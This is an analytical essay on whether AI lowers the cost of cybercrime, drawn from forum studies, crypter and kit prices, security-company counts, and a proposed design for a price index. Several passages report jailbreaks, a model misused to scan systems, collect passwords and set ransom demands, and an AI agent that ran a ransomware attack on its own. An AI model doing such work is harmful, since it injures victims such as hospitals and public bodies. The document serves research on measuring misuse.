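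Two researchers then read 3,203 threads. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 from across the topics. A small open-weight language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted programming. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The language model also labelled each thread. It labelled 106 threads as describing a barrier that AI had helped someone overcome and 244 as describing a change in how someone worked. The researchers found that almost all the detailed labels were wrong, so these counts are not reliable evidence of uplift. A trial run on 100 threads had not exposed the problem, because fewer than five of them received either label. The model did better at the simpler task of finding relevant threads, and about 80% of those it selected were on topic. Relying on that selection alone would still have misled the researchers, because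 it favoured long discussions of programming and left out far more common uses of AI.

The team later extended the data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read a new sample of 575 to study changes in 2026. The language model had picked 548 of them, or 95%, compared with 81% in the first round. The 2026 findings therefore depend even more on the model's selection, which exaggerates the importance of programming. The extension also added about 11,000 threads a month, four times the earlier rate. The team doesn't say whether the increase came from more talk about AI or from a change in the archive's coverage.

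### Beginners, programmers and fraudsters

Beginners gained little, and when they discussed criminal chatbots, they mostly asked for free access or speculated about what the chatbots might do. The researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used one to learn hacking or build a working tool.

One reason is that forums are already full of ready-made scripts that a beginner can run without understanding them. Suppose a script costs $30, and a chatbot writes a similar one for free, but the beginner needs five hours to get it working. If the beginner's time is worth $15 an hour, those five hours are worth $75. Using the chatbot is cheaper than buying the script only if the beginner can get its version working in less than two hours.

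Experienced programmers reported modest gains. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading and listing emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. These users asked a model instead of searching for error messages and sample code, though they spent some of the saved time checking its output. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers found no credible account of a model discovering a new software flaw or making remote-control malware harder to detect.

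Forum members used AI most widely for work that needs large amounts of text or pictures, such as spam blogs, e-books, social-media bots and romance scams. Some of these schemes make only a few hundred dollars a week. From 2024 onwards, blog owners complained that they were earning less, partly because Google's AI summaries kept readers from clicking through. They responded by generating more pages. If income per page halves, a spammer has to publish twice as many pages to earn the same, so AI can increase the volume of spam without making spammers any richer.

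In romance fraud and similar schemes, cheap automation seems to have raised the value of human labour. Forum members said customers had grown wary of chatbots, and they advised a seller who worked with a real woman to advertise this and charge more. A price index that combined automated and human conversation services could show no change while the price of automated services fell and the price of human ones rose.

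Some forum members were frustrated that jailbreaks for mainstream models soon stopped working, so they turned to open-weight models, on which a jailbreak keeps working. They found those models slower and less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make misuse difficult enough to hold back large-scale use by beginners, though determined users get around them.

The researchers argue that if AI had really helped malware writers, the forums would contain boasts, tutorials and tools for sale. The lack of such posts is weaker evidence than it may seem, because successful users may keep quiet, and silence can even be a sign of success. Talk about writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined, which the researchers attribute to the methods starting to work well. However, malware writers on these forums never went through a phase of sharing their methods, as the article writers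 did early on.

### Falling prices for software work

From January 2026, large numbers of forum members adopted Claude for programming, as legitimate software companies were doing. They mostly used it to write the ordinary code a criminal business needs rather than for hacking itself, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results.

Many members also reported that prices for software services were dropping and that freelance work was becoming scarce. Others announced that they had finished an AI-assisted project, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Sophos found similar worries about lost work in malware development and scripting on the forums it watches, but it gives no prices either.

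These complaints are what one would expect if AI had made software cheaper to produce. Programmers would work faster and offer more projects, some of which would go unsold, and freelance work would be scarce because customers would write their own code.

Suppose a programmer used to charge $200 for a job that took ten hours, and sold eight jobs a month. With AI the job takes three hours, competitors drive the price down to $80, and the programmer sells five jobs a month. Pay per hour rises from $20 to about $27, but monthly income falls from $1,600 to $400. Each customer who still buys saves $120.

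Hughes and colleagues observe that AI coding has become a new baseline rather than a way to get rich. But AI could still help attackers substantially even if developers earn little, because competition can push developers to pass their savings on to the people who buy the software and use it in attacks.

The study doesn't measure the fall in prices, because it gives no price for the same job before and after January 2026. People who lose customers also have more reason to post than people who are busy. Some complaints are about legitimate work. In one thread from late 2025, a freelance web developer blamed AI for the many new competitors on ordinary job sites. Layoffs could push skilled programmers out of legitimate jobs and into the underground, which the researchers think may become AI's most important effect on cybercrime. Criminal prices could then fall partly because more programmers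 needed the money, and not only because each one worked faster.

### Services that disguise malware

Actual prices are available for one specialised kind of criminal programming, the crypters that hide malware. Sellers have to keep rewriting crypters as antivirus companies learn to recognise the files they produce. In *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026) analysed 491 threads about crypters on a Russian-language forum from January 2020 to August 2025. The table gives examples of the prices advertised there.

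| What the customer buys | List price |
|---|---|
| Automatic treatment of one file | From $5 |
| Unlimited automatic treatment | $109 a month |
| A tool to run oneself | $200 a week or $600 a month |
| A handmade service | $500–$1,000 a week |
| A professional subscription | $3,000 a month |
| A full-time developer | $5,000–$15,000 a month |

The last row comes from job adverts and is the closest thing to a wage for criminal programming. It covers one specialised job, and the study doesn't show whether these salaries rose or fell.

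A price trend pieced together from different sources would be misleading, because the sources may describe different services. The $5 price comes from a service launched in 2022, while the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence agency, gives $25 as the starting price for one automatic treatment. Recorded Future, a security company, explains that fees depend on the number and type of files, the length of the service and the seller's reputation.

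As with jailbreaks, the real price depends on how long the product works. Some sellers on the Russian-language forum promise three to seven days without detection, with a free repeat if antivirus software catches the file sooner. AI could lower the cost per day by helping sellers rewrite their code, or raise it by helping defenders detect that code, even if the adverts stay the same.

Jeannot and colleagues did not measure how prices changed or how often sellers entered and left the market. One established seller posted from 2022 to 2025, but experienced forum members estimate that most crypter sellers are frauds or do substandard work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a new service went on sale in autumn 2025, costs $450 to $2,000 a month and already has several unrelated criminal groups as customers, according to the security company Proofpoint. One example doesn't show how often new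 services appear, though. Moderators also make some sellers pay a deposit, often $500 to $1,500, to keep trading. A model can help a newcomer write code but can't supply a deposit or a reputation, so easier programming may not bring in many successful sellers.

Jeannot's team also used a language model to sort threads, and got much better results than Hughes's team. In a test on 100 threads, the model told sellers, buyers and others apart with 98% accuracy. It was more capable than the model Hughes's team used, and an advert usually makes clear whether its author is buying or selling, whereas deciding whether AI has changed someone's work takes more interpretation. Language models may therefore be good enough to collect prices from adverts even if they can't yet measure uplift from conversations.

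Jeannot and colleagues cite *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum* (Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán, 2021), a study of eleven years of posts on HackForums. Akyazi and colleagues looked for 28 known kinds of criminal service and found nine. Web traffic, fake reputation and networks of hijacked computers made up more than 60% of the services on offer. The mix changed little, even after police seized major criminal markets. This doesn't show that the sellers were stable, because the mix could stay the same even if rivals replaced every vendor. The study appeared before ChatGPT, so repeating it could show whether AI has since changed what criminals sell.

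### Services that AI should barely affect

Programming and writing are exposed services, meaning AI could plausibly make them cheaper to produce. Researchers also need comparison services that AI should barely affect.

*The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) by TRM Labs, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing software, points to two candidates for comparison. TRM has seen no AI in the laundering of ransom payments, probably because criminals had already automated that step. In the drug trade, it found AI mainly in advertising, and buyers distrusted markets that looked AI-built. Drug prices would be an imperfect comparison because a drug shortage could change them without affecting programmers.

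AI can also affect a service indirectly. Hughes and colleagues saw much more discussion in 2026 of phone farms, which are racks of mobile phones that make automated accounts look like ordinary users. A language model doesn't make phones cheaper, but people who run more bots need more phones. AI could therefore raise the price of using a phone farm, which would make phone farms a poor comparison service.

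None of these studies gives matched prices over time for a service exposed to AI and a comparison service. They can help researchers choose what to compare, but not estimate AI's effect on price.

### Counting adverts and scoring adoption

Some security companies' figures suggest much faster change than the forum study does. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, examined about 4,000 entries from 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets. It found that posts about AI-powered criminal tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026, a 39-fold increase (Muncaster 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*).

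Muncaster doesn't say whether Halcyon removed repeated adverts. Repeats could have inflated the total, since sellers use bots on Telegram and Flashpoint describes heavy spamming there by sellers of AI tools. One bot that posted daily in 20 channels would produce 560 posts in February, so three could account for the whole total. Most of the offers Halcyon found were for jailbroken or stolen AI services, starting at 10 cents for a stolen ChatGPT account. Some may have been fake, since Hughes and colleagues noticed more fake offers of Claude access from January.

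The number of adverts could fall even as use grows. Flashpoint reports that criminals increasingly run automated tools on their own computers and so need public sellers less.

*Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (Ricaldi, Allodi and colleagues, 2026) examined archived pages from 25,065 dark-web sites and found no comparable surge. The share of content about AI-generated images and video stayed roughly flat. The data end in January 2026 and exclude Telegram, so they don't contradict Halcyon's count. They also measure how much text appears on websites, which may not match how many people read it or buy anything.

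TRM's index scores each of four kinds of cryptocurrency crime from 0 to 100 on how common AI is, how many stages of the crime involve it and how advanced its use is. Experts supply the score where TRM can't measure something directly. The overall index rose from about 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026.

A crime's score also rises when AI is used in more of its stages, so that rise doesn't mean that almost twice as many criminals use AI. Suppose AI spreads from two of a crime's five stages to four, while the share of crimes that involve AI stays the same. If the number of stages counts for a third of the score, the score rises by 13 points, half the rise in TRM's overall index.

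A single advanced attack can also affect the sophistication score. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig disclosed a ransomware attack in which an AI agent explored the network, stole passwords and encrypted data without human direction. The attack demonstrated a new capability, but it didn't show that criminals could make money this way, because the victim had no reliable way to pay.

TRM's scam reports are more direct evidence that scammers use AI. The share of reports in which AI was part of the scam has risen about 13-fold since 2022. The share that mentioned AI at all rose about 25-fold, because victims had also begun asking chatbots whether an offer was a scam, so a simple keyword count would have overstated the growth in scammers' use of AI.

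Neither Halcyon's count nor TRM's index measures what an attack costs or how much harm it does. TRM says AI has not yet fundamentally changed the economics of ransomware.

### Whether beginners gain

A stronger argument for the security companies' view than these two numbers is that beginners don't need to use AI well if they can buy something a more skilled person made with it. TRM cites a ransomware kit that Anthropic found on sale for $400 to $1,200 and that buyers could use without programming. Rapid7 accepts that many criminal AI services are overhyped or short-lived, but argues that demand is real and that AI saves attackers time and lowers the skill they need. Group-IB (2026) concludes that cybercrime is getting cheaper. These companies also investigate attacks and closed groups that a study of open forums misses.

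The two sides agree on a good deal. ReliaQuest and Hughes's team both found criminals more interested in mainstream and open-weight models than in ones built for crime. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes adoption in early 2026 as widespread but uneven, a description that also fits the forum study.

They differ most over beginners, partly because each side observes different things. Hughes and colleagues mainly looked for beginners who used AI themselves. Beginners can also benefit by buying a kit that AI made cheaper or better. But criminals sold ready-made kits long before ChatGPT, so a price of $400 is weak evidence of AI's effect without an earlier price for a similar product.

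Criminals' recruitment adverts give some support to the view that expertise still helps people get more from AI. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more adverts from criminals who want to hire or work with people skilled in using AI. They would have little reason to pay for that skill if anyone could get the same results. People without the skill could also benefit from AI by paying someone who has it.

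If kits and hired help are bringing beginners into crime, the number of attackers should grow even while beginners on forums struggle to write code. TRM reports that the number of active ransomware groups rose by 21% between 2024 and 2025, possibly because of AI tools. But one group can split into several without anyone new joining, so a count of groups doesn't measure how many members are new to crime. A rise in first-time attackers would be better evidence.

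## What market data miss or distort

Market data can understate how much AI helps attackers, because a criminal who gets help from AI without buying anything from other criminals leaves no price, listing or sale to record. The data can also overstate it, because fraud and publicity produce many adverts for things that don't work. Prices can also stay the same while attacks get cheaper to carry out.

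### Attackers who need no seller

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes one criminal who used its model Claude directly for extortion and another who used it to build ransomware for sale.

An extortionist using Claude targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The full version of Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) explains that Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, helped choose which data to steal and worked out how much money to demand. The attacker demanded between $75,000 and more than $500,000, and threatened to publish the data if the victims didn't pay. Anthropic thinks such an attack would otherwise have required a team.

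Very little of this would appear in market records. Without Claude, the attacker might have bought access from brokers. At the 2025 average of $671, access to 17 organisations would have cost about $11,400. That is less than 0.1% of the $14 million that Chainalysis traced to brokers that year, so the missing purchases would be hard to notice even in a complete record of brokers' sales. A single ransom payment at the bottom of the range would be more than six times the cost of that access. Claude's plans for making money included selling the stolen data, but such a sale would look like any other sale of stolen data.

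From January 2025, a ransomware seller advertised on criminal forums, asking $400 for the ransomware, $800 for a full kit and $1,200 for a tool to hide malware from antivirus software. The seller seemed unable to write or repair the difficult parts without Claude. Someone watching the forums could have recorded a new vendor and three list prices, but not how much AI had helped. The seller would probably have had no product without Claude, so there is no earlier cost to compare. Buyers gained only if the kit was cheaper or better than its rivals. If a similar kit already sold for $1,000, a buyer who paid $800 saved $200, however much Claude had helped the seller.

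Anthropic could investigate both criminals because they used its service. It found these cases and chose to publish them, so they can't show how common direct use is.

Government hackers may also benefit from AI without trading on forums. Anthropic describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities. The regime used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could send. AI reduces the training they need, but prices in criminal markets don't reflect that reduction.

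Market data can also miss how much AI helps gangs that do most of their work themselves, as Storm's owners seem to have done when they advertised their own pharmacy. If a gang's programmers work faster with AI, the gang may still buy and sell the same things as before.

### The move to private models

Criminals who run open-weight models on their own machines are even harder to observe, because no AI developer sees their requests. Flashpoint's *Cybercrime at Machine Speed* (2026) reports that this is becoming more common. According to Ian Gray, the company's head of intelligence, criminals not long ago developed AI tools together and outsourced work in public, but now they run ready-made models on private infrastructure.

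If he is right, forum activity could fall as AI becomes more useful, but it would also fall if criminals lost interest in AI. Flashpoint doesn't say how many criminals have made the move. It also sells monitoring of closed criminal groups, so it benefits if customers believe that public sources miss the real threat. ReliaQuest saw a similar shift towards open-weight models, which makes the direction of the shift credible, but nobody has measured how large it is.

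People may also talk less about using AI in the later stages of a crime. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examines discussion in nine fraud communities on Dread, a darknet forum, from 2018 to January 2026. Talk of generative AI had spread widely in communities that share hacking and fraud techniques but had barely reached those focused on forging documents, exploiting banks and laundering money.

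Fraudsters may have little use for AI in these later stages, or the data may miss that use. The four communities that cover these stages supplied only 10% of the 67,976 posts, and someone who has found a good way to launder money has little reason to explain it to strangers. Dread doesn't host sales, and the researchers left out the channels that criminal shops run there. In addition, 8.8% of users wrote 48.4% of the posts and comments.

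### Why open markets attract bad goods

In the 2000s, criminals sold stolen card numbers on open chat channels for $0.50 to $12 each, although some of the accounts behind them held thousands of dollars. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) asked why anyone who could empty such an account would sell it so cheaply.

In their explanation, a seller knows whether a card works and how many other people have already bought it, but the buyer has to guess. Many sellers are also "rippers", who take the money and deliver nothing. Buyers therefore offer only what an average listing is worth to them. That is too little for the owners of good cards, who leave. The average gets worse, buyers lower their offers, and more good sellers leave. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970 using the example of defective used cars, or "lemons".

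In the extreme case, all trade stops. Suppose that goods are worth anything from $0 to $100 to their sellers, with every value equally common, and that each is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could judge quality, every item could find a buyer. If they can't, then at a price of p only goods worth less than p to their sellers are on offer. These are worth p/2 to sellers on average, so buyers will pay at most

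1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p,

which is below the asking price whatever p is. At $80, for example, buyers would pay only $60.

Real criminal markets survive because newcomers know no better, some people are looking for partners, and others have stolen things they can't use. Herley and Florêncio treat the risk of meeting a ripper as a tax on every deal. In their example, a working card earns its buyer $35 and costs $3.50, and buyers want to double their money. If c is the share of cards that rippers sell, then

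$35 × (1 − c) = 2 × $3.50,

so c is 80%. For every 1,000 cards sold, rippers collect $2,800 and honest sellers $700.

The 80% is only an illustration, because the $35 assumes a typical fraud of $350 and banks that stop 90% of it. If banks stopped 98%, a working card would earn only $7, and the same $3.50 price would imply no rippers.

Criminals can avoid the tax by dealing repeatedly with people they trust or by forming a gang. Herley and Florêncio therefore expect the profitable work to happen inside organised groups, while open channels fill with goods that are easy to get but hard to turn into money. Similarly, someone with a very effective AI attack tool may prefer to use it rather than sell it, leaving researchers to collect the prices of worse ones.

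More cheating can also look like uplift. In the same example, if rippers' share of the cards rises from 50% to 80%, the price buyers will pay falls by 60%, from $8.75 to $3.50, but each working card still costs them $17.50 on average. Fake offers of access to Claude, which became more common in 2026, could lower the average price of AI accounts in this way.

### Markets that limit cheating

In *Then and Now*, Allodi, Corradin and Massacci reply that criminals have learned to run better markets. The researchers compare a German card-fraud forum, whose database leaked in 2010, with a Russian-language forum for attack tools, which they joined in 2011.

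The German forum didn't enforce its rules. Members needed five posts before they could trade, yet more than half of those in the main trading area had entered it before reaching five. Banned members had higher reputation scores than members in good standing. Known scammers received about as many private messages as members in good standing, and most of these messages were about trades, so buyers evidently couldn't tell who the scammers were.

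On the Russian-language forum, applicants had to prove they belonged to other criminal forums. Only members with more than 30 posts could rate others, and reputation scores generally rose with rank. Buyers who felt cheated could present evidence to the administrators. In three documented disputes, worth $390 to $2,800, the administrators banned two sellers and cleared the third. A ban matters more when the seller can't easily rejoin under another name.

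Some markets also use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery. Escrow stops a seller from disappearing with the money but may not protect the buyer from a hidden defect. For example, some phishing kits secretly send a copy of the stolen passwords to the kit's author, and a buyer could easily approve the payment before noticing.

Some sellers on open markets deliver what they advertise. Leaked records show that vDOS carried out attacks for its customers, and Thomas and colleagues received most of the fake Twitter accounts they bought as a test. But Lin and colleagues paid for criminal chatbots that never arrived. Herley and Florêncio's argument therefore applies better to some markets than to others.

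*You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) compares 23 criminal markets on the features that discourage cheating. Researchers could give more weight to prices from markets that have these features, but such markets are also harder to study. Allodi's team could analyse every message on a failed German forum, but didn't download all of a stricter Russian-language one because doing so would have exposed them.

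### Adverts, press coverage and sales pitches

Even when the goods are real, adverts are a poor measure of sales. Herley and Florêncio criticise an estimate by the security company Symantec, which found cards advertised for a total of $163 million and put their potential value at $5.3 billion by assuming that every card would lead to a typical fraud of $350. If only a quarter of the cards sold and buyers doubled their money, the total would be $82 million, about 65 times less, and Herley and Florêncio consider even that high.

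Counts of posts about criminal AI differ even more. Flashpoint found more than 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for crime in the first half of 2026, or about 3.7 million a month. Halcyon counted 1,486 posts about AI-powered criminal tools in February, about 1/2,500 of Flashpoint's monthly average. The companies searched different sources and counted different kinds of posts. Neither figure shows how many people bought a tool, just as the leaked chatbot's registrations didn't show how many users had paid.

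Press coverage can create demand for a product that adds little. Hughes and colleagues quote people who claimed to have developed a widely reported criminal chatbot. These self-described developers complained that the media never mentioned that anyone could get equally good results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. Forum members still asked for such chatbots, and each request gives security companies and journalists more activity to report.

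Herley and Florêncio argue that exaggerated reports of criminal profits draw more people into crime. Many of these newcomers earn almost nothing, but everyone else still has to filter their spam. Publicity about AI could therefore increase the number of attacks even if the tools didn't help attackers.

### Prices that don't move

Sellers often set round prices, like the $400, $800 and $1,200 in Anthropic's ransomware case. If AI saves a seller $40 on a $400 kit, and the seller changes prices only in steps of $100, the list price will stay at $400. After several small savings, the price may drop to $300, and researchers could wrongly credit the whole drop to the latest model.

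A steady price can also hide a change in quality. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen more complaints about technical debt, the repair work that builds up when people write software hastily. As with jailbreaks, a tool that stops working sooner costs more per month of use, even if its list price stays the same.

Attackers may also keep the money they save. Suppose a gang has $6,000 a month to spend on attacks that each require $400 of bought access and $600 in wages, and AI then cuts the wages to $200.

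| What the gang does | Attacks a month | Spending on access | Wages | Saving kept as profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 6 | $2,400 | $3,600 | $0 |
| Uses AI and keeps the saving | 6 | $2,400 | $1,200 | $2,400 |
| Uses AI and pays for more attacks | 10 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

Suppose AI cuts a gang's cost per attack by 40%. If the gang keeps the saving, it buys no more access than before, and the number of victims doesn't rise. If it spends the saving on more attacks, it buys 67% more access, which could push up the price of access. Millares (2026), in *Flashpoint*, quotes the company's analysts as saying that lower costs leave attackers with "resources to spare" for more attacks. Flashpoint doesn't measure how much attackers reinvest, but even partial reinvestment would make access prices a misleading guide to the total cost of an attack.

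### Would real gains create a market?

Hughes and colleagues argue that real gains from AI would lead to tools for sale, which fits the way crime-as-a-service grew. Early attack tools were hard to use, so people charged for help with them, and sellers later combined the tools and the help into a single service.

This argument is persuasive for tools that many small-time criminals could use but couldn't easily make. Suppose a programmer spends $5,000 worth of time on a phishing kit and 100 fraudsters will each pay $100 for it. Selling the kit brings in $10,000, and the programmer may lose little by sharing it because there are plenty of potential victims. If AI cut the time needed to $500 worth, we would expect many more programmers to offer kits.

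The argument is weaker for attacks that work only while they are secret. Someone who used AI to find a new software flaw might earn $50,000 by exploiting it. Selling it to 100 people at $100 each would bring in only $10,000, and their attacks would soon alert the software's developer.

Criminal service prices are a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers when a general-purpose model can do the job without a middleman. If a fraudster can get the same result from a mainstream chatbot in an hour, and values that hour at $15, a seller can't charge more than $15. If a better model does it in ten minutes, the limit falls to $2.50, so sellers have less to offer even though AI has become more useful to the fraudster. The chatbot can also answer questions that customers used to pay people to answer.

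Hughes and colleagues saw an example of this. Some forum members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human. Others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no trade in such bots developed.

The researchers' keyword search could also miss a market, because malware sellers don't have to explain how they wrote their code. Up to the end of 2025, the only AI-assisted products the team found on sale were fairly trivial. Yet the ransomware seller that Anthropic described had been advertising on forums since January 2025. Both findings can be right if the seller's adverts didn't mention AI or appeared outside the archive the team searched.

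The missing market is therefore reasonable evidence that, up to the end of 2025, AI had given small-time criminals few powerful new tools they could share. It is much weaker evidence about closed groups or people who use a mainstream model for their own attacks. Some new trades appeared on the forums in 2026, including removing the watermarks that AI companies add to generated images.

### How to check for each bias

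The direction in this table is the likely error in an estimate of uplift that relies on list prices and counts of adverts.

| Source of bias | Likely error | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use mainstream AI accounts directly | Too low | AI developers' records of misuse and bans |
| Attackers run their own models | Too low | Examination of seized computers and malware samples |
| Gangs and governments do the work themselves | Too low | Investigations of attacks and leaked internal records |
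| Sales move between open and closed venues | Either way | Separate price series for each venue |
| Rippers post fake listings | Too high | Test purchases and prices per working unit |
| Sellers repeat adverts or copy products in the news | Too high | Removal of duplicates and comparison with payments |
| Security companies exaggerate the threat | Too high | Published counting rules and independent data |
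| Sellers stick to round prices | Too low, then too high if the price suddenly drops | Records of discounts and actual payments |
| Quality changes at the same price | Too low if quality improves, too high if it worsens | The same performance test at regular intervals |
| Vendors or attackers keep the saving | Too low | Leaked accounts and estimates of hours per attack |
| A general-purpose model replaces a paid service | Too low | Sales volumes and counts of attacks |

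## Designing a price index that could detect AI uplift

No published price series follows the same AI-exposed and comparison services over time, in the same venues, with regular tests of what buyers receive. A research team could build one with existing methods. The team would have to separate the effect of AI from changes in quality, venues and vendors, and decide before seeing the results which findings would count as evidence of uplift.

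### Choosing what to price

The team should choose services by listing a few common attacks, breaking each into purchased inputs and hours of the attacker's own work, and estimating each input's share of the cost. Murray and colleagues did a similar breakdown using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They estimated that AI has the largest effect on three of the catalogue's 14 categories: getting into a system, running malicious code there, and doing damage. These are expert guesses, but the team could use them to decide where to look for services exposed to AI.

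The exposed group might include phishing kits, scam writing, custom programming and services that disguise malware. The comparison group might include money laundering, SIM card rental and stolen streaming accounts. Independent raters should score each service's exposure before anyone looks at its prices. Otherwise the team could easily classify a service as exposed because its price had fallen.

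The two groups should also be alike in other ways. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, British job adverts fell in occupations exposed to AI relative to other occupations. But exposure correlated at 0.82 with how easily people can do a job from home, so changes in remote work could also explain the fall. Criminal services that AI can help with are mostly desk work too. An index that compared scam writing with drug smuggling would count anything else that affects people who work at a computer as an effect of AI.

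### Keeping the records comparable

The team should choose its venues at the start and keep to them, because prices differ widely between venues. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) found a median price for hacking tools of $100 on forums in the Cambridge archive that Hughes and colleagues used, and $2,000 on a Russian market that vets its members. An index that switched from the first source to the second would show a 20-fold increase even if no seller had changed a price.

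A change of source can distort a careful index of legal prices too. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the list prices of AI models, using archived web pages up to July 2026 and live pages for August. Of the 295 listings in the July data, 286 were missing in August, although the price of the typical model that appeared in both months had not changed. Including August would have changed the estimated price decline from 40% to 52% a year, so Zhu ended the main series in July. The team running a criminal index should track any new venue alongside the old ones for several months before adding it. When a venue closes, the team should recalculate the earlier figures without it.

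To measure vendor churn, researchers have to recognise vendors who change their names. Saxena and Van Dijck (2023), in *VendorLink*, trained a language model to compare the writing style of darknet adverts. In one set of markets, it found 15 vendors who had moved between markets and 71 possible aliases. Style will become weaker evidence as more vendors use AI to write their adverts. Researchers should therefore look for a second match, such as a reused payment address or an old customer login that still works. They could then publish two churn rates, one that merges only confirmed aliases and one that also merges probable ones.

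The index should track what a few hypothetical customers with fixed needs would pay, such as one who needs ten files a month. Averaging advertised prices would mix different units. For example, one crypter service that Jeannot and colleagues describe charged $5 a file or $109 a month for unlimited files. A customer with ten files a month would pay $5 a file, while one with 100 would pay $1.09 a file.

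Transaction prices are harder to get than list prices, but some appear in seized databases, leaked accounts, court records and forum disputes. These records won't cover every month, though they can show how much less than the list price buyers pay. If the usual discount on a $100 kit grew from 10% to 30%, buyers would pay $70 instead of $90, and an index of list prices would miss that 22% fall.

The team also needs to measure quality and sales. For quality, it should run the same harmless test on each service every month, such as checking how many accounts still work after a week. It can estimate sales from stock levels, order numbers and payments. If a service disappears, the team should record it as unavailable rather than carry its last price forward.

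Every revision should be public, with the older versions still available. Zhu's data include the source address and collection time of each price. A criminal index would have to keep the addresses private, but outside auditors could check a random sample, which should cover every source. Zhu checked 40 prices by hand and all were correct, but none came from the archived pages that the main series depends on.

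### Adjusting for quality

Quality adjustment by regression estimates how much buyers pay for each feature, then removes the part of a price change that comes from changes in those features. Nurmi and colleagues fitted a simple regression of this kind to Genesis Market, which sold stolen logins in bundles, one for each victim:

price = $6.26 + $0.05 × number of services the victim had logins for.

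The victim's country did not affect the price. If the average bundle grew from 40 services to 140, the average price would rise from $8.26 to $13.26, or 61%. A buyer who wanted 40 services would still pay $8.26, so the quality-adjusted price would not change.

With many months of data, the regression also includes a separate effect for each month. The quality-adjusted change between two months is

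change in average log price − (value of quality × change in average quality).

Zhu applied this method to AI models, using benchmark scores to measure quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log list price rose by 0.07 a year, but improvements in the models on sale were worth 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted change was 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year, a fall of 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). Tracking each model's own price showed a fall of only 7%, because nearly all the improvement came from new models, which had no earlier price to compare. An index of criminal service prices that tracked only established vendors would miss newcomers who used AI to sell something better or cheaper.

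The measured fall in AI prices also depends on which models the index covers. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a given standard and estimates that its price falls 13-fold each year. Zhu's estimate covers the whole range of models on sale and shows a much slower fall. An attacker who can choose the cheapest adequate model may therefore gain more than Zhu's figure suggests.

A quality score has to measure how far apart products are as well as rank them correctly. Zhu suspected that some models had seen the questions in six benchmarks during training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but reduced the estimated price fall from 40% to 29% a year. With another way of handling errors in the scores, the estimate dropped from 59% to 32%. Researchers could avoid some of this problem by using natural units, such as working accounts or days without detection, because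 ten working accounts are twice as many as five.

### Comparing exposed and comparison services

Prices in criminal markets can change after a model release for many reasons other than AI uplift. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) found that reports of cryptocurrency crime to one website jumped by about 720 a week after ChatGPT's release. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the same month, and a study with no comparison series can't separate the effects of the two events.

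Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose the average price of exposed services falls from $100 to $63 while that of comparison services falls from $100 to $90. Exposed services now cost 63/90 = 70% as much as comparison services, so the estimated effect of AI is a 30% fall in price.

With data on individual listings, the equation is

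log pᵢₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + β(Eₛ × Aₜ) + δQᵢₛₜ + εᵢₛₜ

for listing i of service s in month t.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| log pᵢₛₜ | The logarithm of the price, so that effects are proportional |
| αₛ | The usual price level of the service, since a phishing kit costs more than a fake account |
| γₜ | Anything that changes all prices in a month, such as a police crackdown |
| β(Eₛ × Aₜ) | E is 1 for exposed services and A is 1 after the AI release, so β is the extra change in exposed services |
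| δQᵢₛₜ | The quality of the listing and what buyers pay for it |
| εᵢₛₜ | Everything else that makes one listing dearer than another |

β converts to a percentage as in the booter studies, so a 30% fall corresponds to a β of −0.357.

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) set out the two main assumptions in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* The first, known as parallel trends, is that the average log prices of both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. The second is that prices did not react before the release. If vendors expected a new model to make their kits obsolete and cut prices early, the estimate would be too small.

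The quality term raises a subtler problem because AI can change quality. Suppose that before the release, good phishing kits came only from experienced vendors, and that afterwards some came from newcomers who charged less because buyers didn't trust them yet. Comparing the prices of equally good kits before and after the release would then also compare vendors with different reputations.

Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, show that controlling for a variable that the event itself can change biases the estimate, and that leaving it out can bias it too. Their example is the effect of job loss on earnings, where occupation matters but can change because of the job loss. Their methods gave an effect about 30% smaller than either including occupation directly or ignoring it. Controlling for the variable's value before the event is sometimes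 enough, but a vendor who enters after a model release has no earlier value.

Where quality has a natural unit, the team can use the price per working unit as the outcome and leave that quality measure out of Q. For other features, it can use each established vendor's quality from before the release, and separately report results that include newcomers.

### Testing the assumptions

Nobody can observe how prices would have moved without AI. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together beforehand, but Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often miss real differences. The lawful job market shows how an earlier trend could be mistaken for an effect of AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites evidence that job postings in occupations highly exposed to AI began falling before ChatGPT's release, around the time the US central bank sharply raised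 interest rates.

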